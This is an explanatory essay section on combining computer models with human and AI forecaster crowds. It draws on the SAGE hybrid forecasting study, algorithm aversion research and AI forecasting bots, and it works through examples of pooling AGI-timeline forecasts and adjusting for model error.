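### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a much larger test, the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, to combine the reasoning of human analysts with machines' ability to process large amounts of data. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes how one competitor, a system called SAGE, performed from April to November 2019.

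The competition had 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and the price of petrol in Nairobi. SAGE had 547 paid forecasters, and a control group of 538 forecast the same questions without computer models. Most of SAGE's models were simple formulas that continue the pattern in past data. The rules required the models to run automatically, sometimes with only a few hours' notice of a new data source.

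SAGE's best pooled forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the control group's best. The competition scored forecasts on a scale from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't comparable with the other Brier scores given here. The improvement is about 10%, but only a small part of it came from adding models to the pool:

| Change to the control group's best forecast | Share of the improvement reached |
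|---|---|
| Use SAGE's method of pooling people's forecasts | 31% |
| Also include the forecasts of SAGE's own forecasters | 97% |
| Also include the models' forecasts | 100% |

Much of the gain may have come from having more forecasters, since SAGE's best pool used both groups' forecasts and so had about twice as many forecasters as the control group. The pooling method also mattered. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and it extremized less than other methods, especially early in the season.

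The table understates what the models contributed, because many of SAGE's forecasters had seen the models' predictions before making their own. On questions where SAGE had its strongest model, pooled forecasts from people who had seen model predictions scored 6% better than those from people who hadn't. Adding the model directly to the pool improved the score by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

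Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need some expertise to know when to use a model and when to ignore it.

The models were about as accurate as the average forecaster and slightly less accurate than the best pool of people. The models and the people also did well on different questions. The correlation between the best model's scores and the human pool's was only 0.3, so combining them is worthwhile. The models' worst forecasts mostly came from faulty data, and a person checking the data could have caught some of them.

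SAGE's best method gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a time series of past data, and four on other questions. The model therefore had more influence when fewer people had answered. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted some of the human forecasts, pools that included a model lost less accuracy than pools without one. An organisation with many questions and few forecasters would gain more than the 2–3% from a hybrid system.

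### Algorithm aversion

People can benefit from a formula only if they are willing to use it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's forecast to a formula's, especially after seeing the formula make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less likely to choose it afterwards, even if they had seen it do better than a human. They lost confidence in a formula faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

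In 2018 the three researchers reported a partial remedy, which was to let people adjust the formula's forecasts. This made people considerably more willing to use an imperfect formula, and they forecast more accurately as a result. It worked even when they could make only very small adjustments, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much.

SAGE's designers tested this remedy with two groups. One could choose between models, change the models' data and adjust the results. The other saw one model's forecast and couldn't change it. The extra control didn't reliably make people more accurate, and they rarely used it. This doesn't refute the 2018 result, because SAGE's forecasters were always free to ignore the model, while participants in the earlier study had to choose between a model's forecasts and their own.

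Training forecasters may help more. SAGE gave some forecasters a half-hour cartoon course on probability, how the models worked and how far to trust them. Their later forecasts were about half a standard deviation better than those of people who had read popular articles about forecasting instead. The course covered several subjects, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better use of the models.

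Too much trust in a model can also give it more weight than intended. Suppose everyone in a crowd moves halfway towards a model's forecast, and the organiser then averages the crowd with the model. The model now has three quarters of the weight, though the organiser may think it has half. The crowd's forecasts will also be more alike, so fewer of their errors will cancel. The organiser can avoid this by collecting people's forecasts before showing them the model's.

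### AI systems as forecasters

SAGE's models could forecast only the questions that their designers had matched with data. Newer AI systems, often called bots, can search the news, reason about almost any question and give a probability. Like models, they are cheap to run and can answer thousands of questions, but as with a person, nobody can write down the assumptions behind their answers.

Metaculus holds tournaments in which bots compete with ten of its best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The score is based on the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A 20-point gap means the bots typically gave the outcome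 about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3% less.

A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, which corresponds to assigning about 11% less probability to the actual outcome. Adding bots beyond the top ten made the result worse because most of them were weaker and their errors did not cancel. Four of the ten professionals also did better than every individual bot.

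Bots tend to make similar forecasts, which limits the gain from pooling them. Aitchison and colleagues tested combinations of five AI models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best set of five forecasts included two from a model they had trained for forecasting and one from each of three other models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the reported gains are probably too high.

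Repeated forecasts from one AI system also differ a little, and averaging them improves accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten had 0.1140, with most of the gain coming from the first five. The score improved to 0.1125 when another AI looked for disagreements between the ten forecasts, searched for facts that might settle them, and changed the average only when it was highly confident.

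### How independent are the bots?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

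*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison because the superforecasters in 2024 had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Normally they work in teams and update their forecasts. This objection applies less to Metaculus, where professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

Good Judgment's other objection, that an AI can copy prediction-market prices, matters more for combining forecasts. Prediction markets let people bet on events, and their prices pool the bettors' opinions into a probability. When an earlier AI model, GPT-4.5, could see these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. An AI that copies the price can look as accurate as the market, but averaging its forecast with the market's adds almost nothing.

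Two studies that kept the AI's forecasts separate from the market price got different results when they combined them:

| Brier score | AI alone | Market alone | Combined | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| *ForecastGym* (2026), four AI models averaged | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.20 |

The AI was less accurate than the market in both studies, but adding its forecasts to the market's helped only in *AIA Forecaster*. Bates and Granger's formula explains why, if the square root of each Brier score is used as the spread of the errors. Under the formula, the less accurate forecast should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the two sets of errors is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. The published scores in *AIA Forecaster* imply a correlation of about 0.81, which is below the ratio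 of 0.94, so the AI should get some weight. Those in *ForecastGym* imply a correlation of about 0.92, which is above the ratio of 0.90, so the AI should get none.

The choice of human crowd also affects the comparison. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that an average of AI models had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), whereas a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that 12 AI models together matched about 900 people. Those people were volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time. Market traders are much harder to match because they can keep reacting to news and to each other.

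AI can also help by advising human forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, even when researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment didn't establish why. People may have benefited from the assistant's advice, or just from thinking about the question for longer.

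Combining people and AI doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Markets with both people and AI traders had the smallest errors in sociology and political science, but markets with only people did best in psychology. In fields where people's errors were much smaller than the AI's, adding AI traders may have made the market price less accurate.

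## How can a model and a crowd be combined for AI?

Nobody can estimate the best weights for a model and a crowd on AGI, because neither has any resolved AGI forecasts. A reader can still combine the two by hand. The figures in the example below are invented, but the gap between them is no wider than some real gaps in 2026.

### Putting both forecasts in the same terms

Suppose a model gives a 67% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2030. Like the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August, it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If there is a 10% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay this past 2030, the overall chance is 0.9 × 67%, or about 60%.

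A crowd gives the same milestone a 19% chance by 2030, assuming it happens this century. The crowd thinks it is 80% likely to happen this century, so the overall chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 19%, or about 15%.

The 10% chance of a slowdown can't come from the model, but a crowd is a good source for it. As Todd notes, superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events. A government's decision to restrict AI resembles those events more than anything in a model's data.

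How the modeller got the date also matters. Some modellers report a single run with every input at its median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that the result can differ significantly from the median of many simulations. For example, suppose AI needs both more chips and a new algorithm, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2030. The single run gives 2030, but the chance that both are ready by then is 25%.

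### Pooling probabilities and pooling years

With equal weights, the linear pool of the model's 60% and the crowd's 15% is 37.5%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, 1.5 and 0.176. This gives √(1.5 × 0.176) ≈ 0.51, or a probability of 34%.

The choice of weights matters more than the choice of pool. The linear pool is 49% when the model gets three quarters of the weight and 26% when it gets one quarter.

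Readers who know only the two median years may want to average those instead, but this gives a different answer. The table shows why by extending the example to other years.

| By the end of | Model | Crowd | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 12% | 31% | 27% |
| 2030 | 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 34% |
| 2035 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 85% | 30% | 57.5% | 61% |
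| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

The model's median is 2029 and the crowd's is 2050, so the average of the medians is between 2039 and 2040. Both pooled forecasts reach 50% earlier, in 2035, because the model assigns much more probability to early dates than the crowd does to late ones.

Averaging medians can also shift the forecast for the wrong reasons. Suppose the crowd becomes more doubtful about the second half of the century, so its median moves to 2090, but it still gives a 20% chance by 2035. The average of the medians becomes 20 years later, while the pooled median stays at 2035.

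A pooled median can also be misleading. The linear pool puts 37.5% of the probability in or before 2030, 30% after 2050, and only 20% from 2031 to 2040. Someone who planned only for 2035 would be planning for a date that isn't especially likely under either forecast.

### Allowing for a wrong model

The model's 60% is the chance of the milestone if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the world. Their formula is

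P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the event and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the true figure is just over one in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

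In the AI example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model's structure is wrong, and that the crowd's 15% is the best forecast in that case. The result is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound in three parts: the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. For a model based on time horizons, the theory might be that AI able to do long enough tasks can automate coding. The model adds a curve and a required horizon, and the calculations are the code. If the theory and the model each have a 90% chance of being good enough, and the calculations have a 98% chance, then the chance that all three are good enough is 79%. That leaves about a 20% chance that at least one is not.

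Errors in the last part are more common than one might expect. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results. The model behind *AI 2027* had a bug that made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months too early, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

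Allowing for error in a model moves the forecast towards whatever one would believe without the model, which isn't always later. For example, if the AI Futures Project had allowed a 20% chance that its model was wrong and, in that case, a 20% chance of the speed-up it inferred in November, its forecast of under 4% would have risen to about 7%.

Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters most for extreme probabilities. The 60% in the example falls by 9 percentage points because a 20% chance of error is large, though hardly excessive for a model of something that has never happened. If the chance of error were one in 1,000, the 60% would fall by less than a tenth of a point.

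### Counting the same opinion twice

After reaching 51%, a reader might average it with the crowd's 15% and get 33%. This counts the crowd twice, because its forecast already makes up a fifth of the weight in the 51%. In the final figure, the crowd has 60% of the weight and the model has 40%:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%.

Ord's formula with the crowd's forecast as the fallback is the same calculation as a linear pool of the model and the crowd, so a reader should choose one weight for the crowd and apply it once. Equal weights amount to assuming a 50% chance that the model is wrong.

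A similar problem arises when crowd members have read the model, because weighting the two equally then gives the model more than half the influence. Crowds rarely report how much a model influenced them, so a reader can't fully correct for this.

Modellers also borrow from each other. In Lifland and colleagues' August update, Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift partly reflects Lifland's view, so averaging the two men's dates gives Lifland's opinion more than half the weight.

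Forecasters can also rely on the same evidence without copying each other. Mowshowitz writes that METR's November report led many people to revise their dates, including the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, all of these revisions went too far.

A second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. If two methods each have an independent 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. If any flaw would be in a part they share, the chance is still 20%. The AI Futures Project's three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive share most of a model, so even though they agree, the chance of error is much closer to 20% than to 4%.

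### Four ways to combine them

Pooling the final probabilities is the easiest method, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts differ. The alternatives need more information.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the final probabilities | Forecasts for the same event and date, and a choice of weights | Hides the reasons for the gap |
| Put the crowd's inputs into the model | A model whose inputs people can forecast | Keeps the model's structure even if it is wrong |
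| Ask both for forecasts that depend on an early indicator | Something measurable that will happen, or fail to, fairly soon | Settles little if both sides already expect the same result |
| Let the modeller adjust the output | Published figures from before and after the adjustment, with reasons | Relies on one person's judgment |

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used the crowd's inputs when they put XPT forecasts into two compute-based models, which made the dates much later. The same method can help explain the gap in the example. Suppose the crowd's growth rates lower the model's figure from 60% to 40%. The crowd's own forecast is still only 15%, so its members must also doubt the model's structure. If they give the structure a 30% chance of being right, and the milestone a 5% chance if it is wrong, their forecast should be

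0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%.

A reader can now agree with part of the crowd's view. For example, someone who accepts the crowd's growth rates but thinks the model's structure has an 80% chance of being right gets 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%.

This also gives a better fallback for Ord's formula. The fallback should be the chance of the milestone if the model is wrong, which is 5% here. The crowd's 15% also allows for some chance that the model is right. Using 5% instead changes the earlier result from 51% to 49%, and the difference would be larger if the reader trusted the model less.

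### Forecasts that depend on an early indicator

In METR's 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This would require effective compute to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

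When participants assumed that AI would outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the original gap seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will reach that ability. This is only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

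Other conditions worked less well. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning tasks, were not very informative because many forecasters already expected AI to reach them by 2027. Forecasters also estimated the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

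An indicator is therefore useful when the two sides expect different outcomes but would interpret a given outcome in much the same way. In the worked example, it could be whether AI's 80% time horizon reaches a working week by the end of 2027.

| | Model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the horizon reaches a week | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 if it does | 76% | 45% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 if it doesn't | 12% | 5% |
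| Overall chance of the milestone by 2030 | 60% | 15% |

If the horizon reaches a week, an equal pool of the new forecasts gives 60.5%. But the weights should change too, because the model gave this result three times the probability that the crowd did. By Bayes' rule, equal weights become three quarters for the model and one quarter for the crowd:

0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 45% ≈ 68%.

If the horizon falls short, the weights reverse and the pooled forecast drops to about 7%. The reader can work out both figures in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

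Kokotajlo did something similar, without probabilities, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. He wrote that he would treat AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. He did move his forecasts earlier, in both April and August, though he gave other reasons as well.

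### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes both its models' output and its authors' all-things-considered forecasts, so readers can see how far the authors moved from the models. The table gives the main examples. TED-AI is the group's term for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Author | Forecast | Model | Adjusted |
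|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Median for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Median for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder | 43% | 60% |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Median for TED-AI | Mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Median for an automated coder | December 2027 | November 2027 |
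| August 2026 | Halstead | Chance of an automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |

Lifland moves his dates for the coding milestone later than the model's, mainly in case the model contains undiscovered mistakes. He then shortens the stages that follow. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that he thinks these stages are too slow in the model because it leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy. The shortening more than offsets the initial delay, so his date for TED-AI, the stronger milestone, is earlier than the model's.

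Kokotajlo has mostly trusted the model over his own intuition. In December 2025, he felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but thought this feeling was probably wrong. He kept the model's median and widened his forecast in both directions, with a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In August, he moved the date one month earlier because AI progress seemed to be running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put an automated coder in mid-2027.

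Halstead thought the model was too confident. According to Lifland and colleagues, he cut its chance of an automated coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Ord's formula gives the same figures if the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, an automated coder has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and about a 40% chance by 2035. Someone with those beliefs should make the same adjustment, though Halstead didn't calculate his this way.

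People using the same model can reach very different forecasts if they choose different inputs and adjustments. In Lifland and colleagues' August update, all three authors' 10th percentiles for the arrival of an automated coder were in the first half of 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

titotal, a critic of such forecasts, mainly objects to basing major life decisions on any model without strong theory or evidence behind it. Adjusting the model by intuition adds neither. titotal also thinks that turning vague beliefs into precise yearly forecasts will "only cement overconfidence". The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better. That is plausible, but the examples from medicine and law show that people can make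 a formula's predictions worse by overruling them.

Tadepalli calls the way people changed their forecasts after METR's November report "suspiciously asymmetric". A simple test for one kind of bias is whether forecasters expect their next revision to go in a particular direction. Those who expect to move to an earlier date should do so now, until they expect future revisions to average out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information and expected to move to somewhat earlier dates once he had more of it. By the April update he wrote with colleagues, his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His December forecast was therefore probably later than his real view, unless he had a good reason to hold back.

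Judgment can also enter through the choice of inputs, before the model runs, and readers can't see it as an adjustment. In August, Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, but they report that Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's output before he set his. They acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

It is too early to say whether the adjustments improve accuracy. Lifland's change in April 2025 looked right by the end of that year. But in August 2026, he and Halstead again moved the model's coding dates later, and by the November update from Lifland and colleagues, both men thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. By their own later view, the August adjustments went in the wrong direction. The published record is still useful because outsiders can check the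 model's output and the adjustments separately once the dates arrive.

### When to lean on the model

A model deserves more weight on a near date than on a distant one. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and wouldn't confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. One simple formula with this property gives a trend that has lasted T years a chance of

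T / (T + t)

of lasting at least another t years. METR's long-run trend goes back about seven years, and the faster one about three.

| Forecast for the end of | Years ahead | Chance that a seven-year trend lasts | Chance that a three-year trend lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 88% | 75% |
| 2030 | 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 2050 | 24 | 23% | 11% |

Using these chances as the model's weight in the worked example gives 44% by 2030 if the model relies on the long-run trend and 34% if it relies on the recent one. These are starting points, because the formula ignores everything except the trend's age. It also doesn't predict the direction of a break. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is correct, the trend broke towards faster progress, and relying instead on a crowd that expected slower progress would have made a forecast worse.

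The quality of the data matters as well as its age. A trend through many systems, measured the same way each time, deserves more weight than one report on one company. The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher depends heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, and much of that report's evidence is hidden from outsiders. The forecast therefore deserves less weight than a forecast for 2027 would normally get.

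A model is also more reliable when its output is something people measure. The trend should get most of the weight in forecasting the date of an eight-hour time horizon, particularly since Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress more than anyone else. To forecast TED-AI, the modeller also has to guess what level of ability is enough and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work, so the crowd should get more weight, especially people who know those other kinds of work. Forecasts of economic growth need further assumptions about adoption and scarce inputs, and a model of AI research includes no data on either.

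### Deciding without agreement

Many decisions don't require a single probability. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the milestone arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the chance of that is above 10%, and both the model's 60% and the crowd's 15% are. If the precaution costs 80, neither probability is high enough to justify it. The disagreement changes the decision only when the cost is between 15 and 60.

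People who refuse to estimate when AGI will arrive still make decisions that depend on it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a student considering law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. A student who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, and would regret going only in that case, may still decide to go. A student who dismisses AGI as too speculative to consider is in effect assuming that it is far away.

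When the two forecasts support different choices, waiting for an indicator may help. Suppose the precaution costs 30. At the pooled 37.5% chance of the milestone, taking it now has an expected benefit of 37.5 − 30 = 7.5. The decision-maker could instead wait until the end of 2027 and take the precaution only if the time horizon reaches a week, which has a pooled chance of 50%. If it does, the chance of the milestone would be 68%, so the expected benefit of waiting is 0.5 × (68 − 30) = 19.

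However, this assumes that the precaution works just as well if it starts only three years before the deadline. If the delay makes it half as effective, waiting is worth only 0.5 × (34 − 30) = 2, and acting now is better. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to gather evidence before the most important decisions.

They recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. They would base security measures on the earlier plausible dates, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for visible job losses before helping displaced workers, but they have to set up the funding and training programmes years earlier.

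Preparing for an early date can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that hasty regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and that these losses are harder to see than a disaster. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for a wide range of dates, one reader thought that work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI arrives early than work aimed at an early arrival is if AI arrives late. The same reader took seriously the counterargument that some work to improve the long-term future has more effect if there is more time to do it. Someone choosing such work might reasonably plan for the crowd's date even if they think the model's is more likely.
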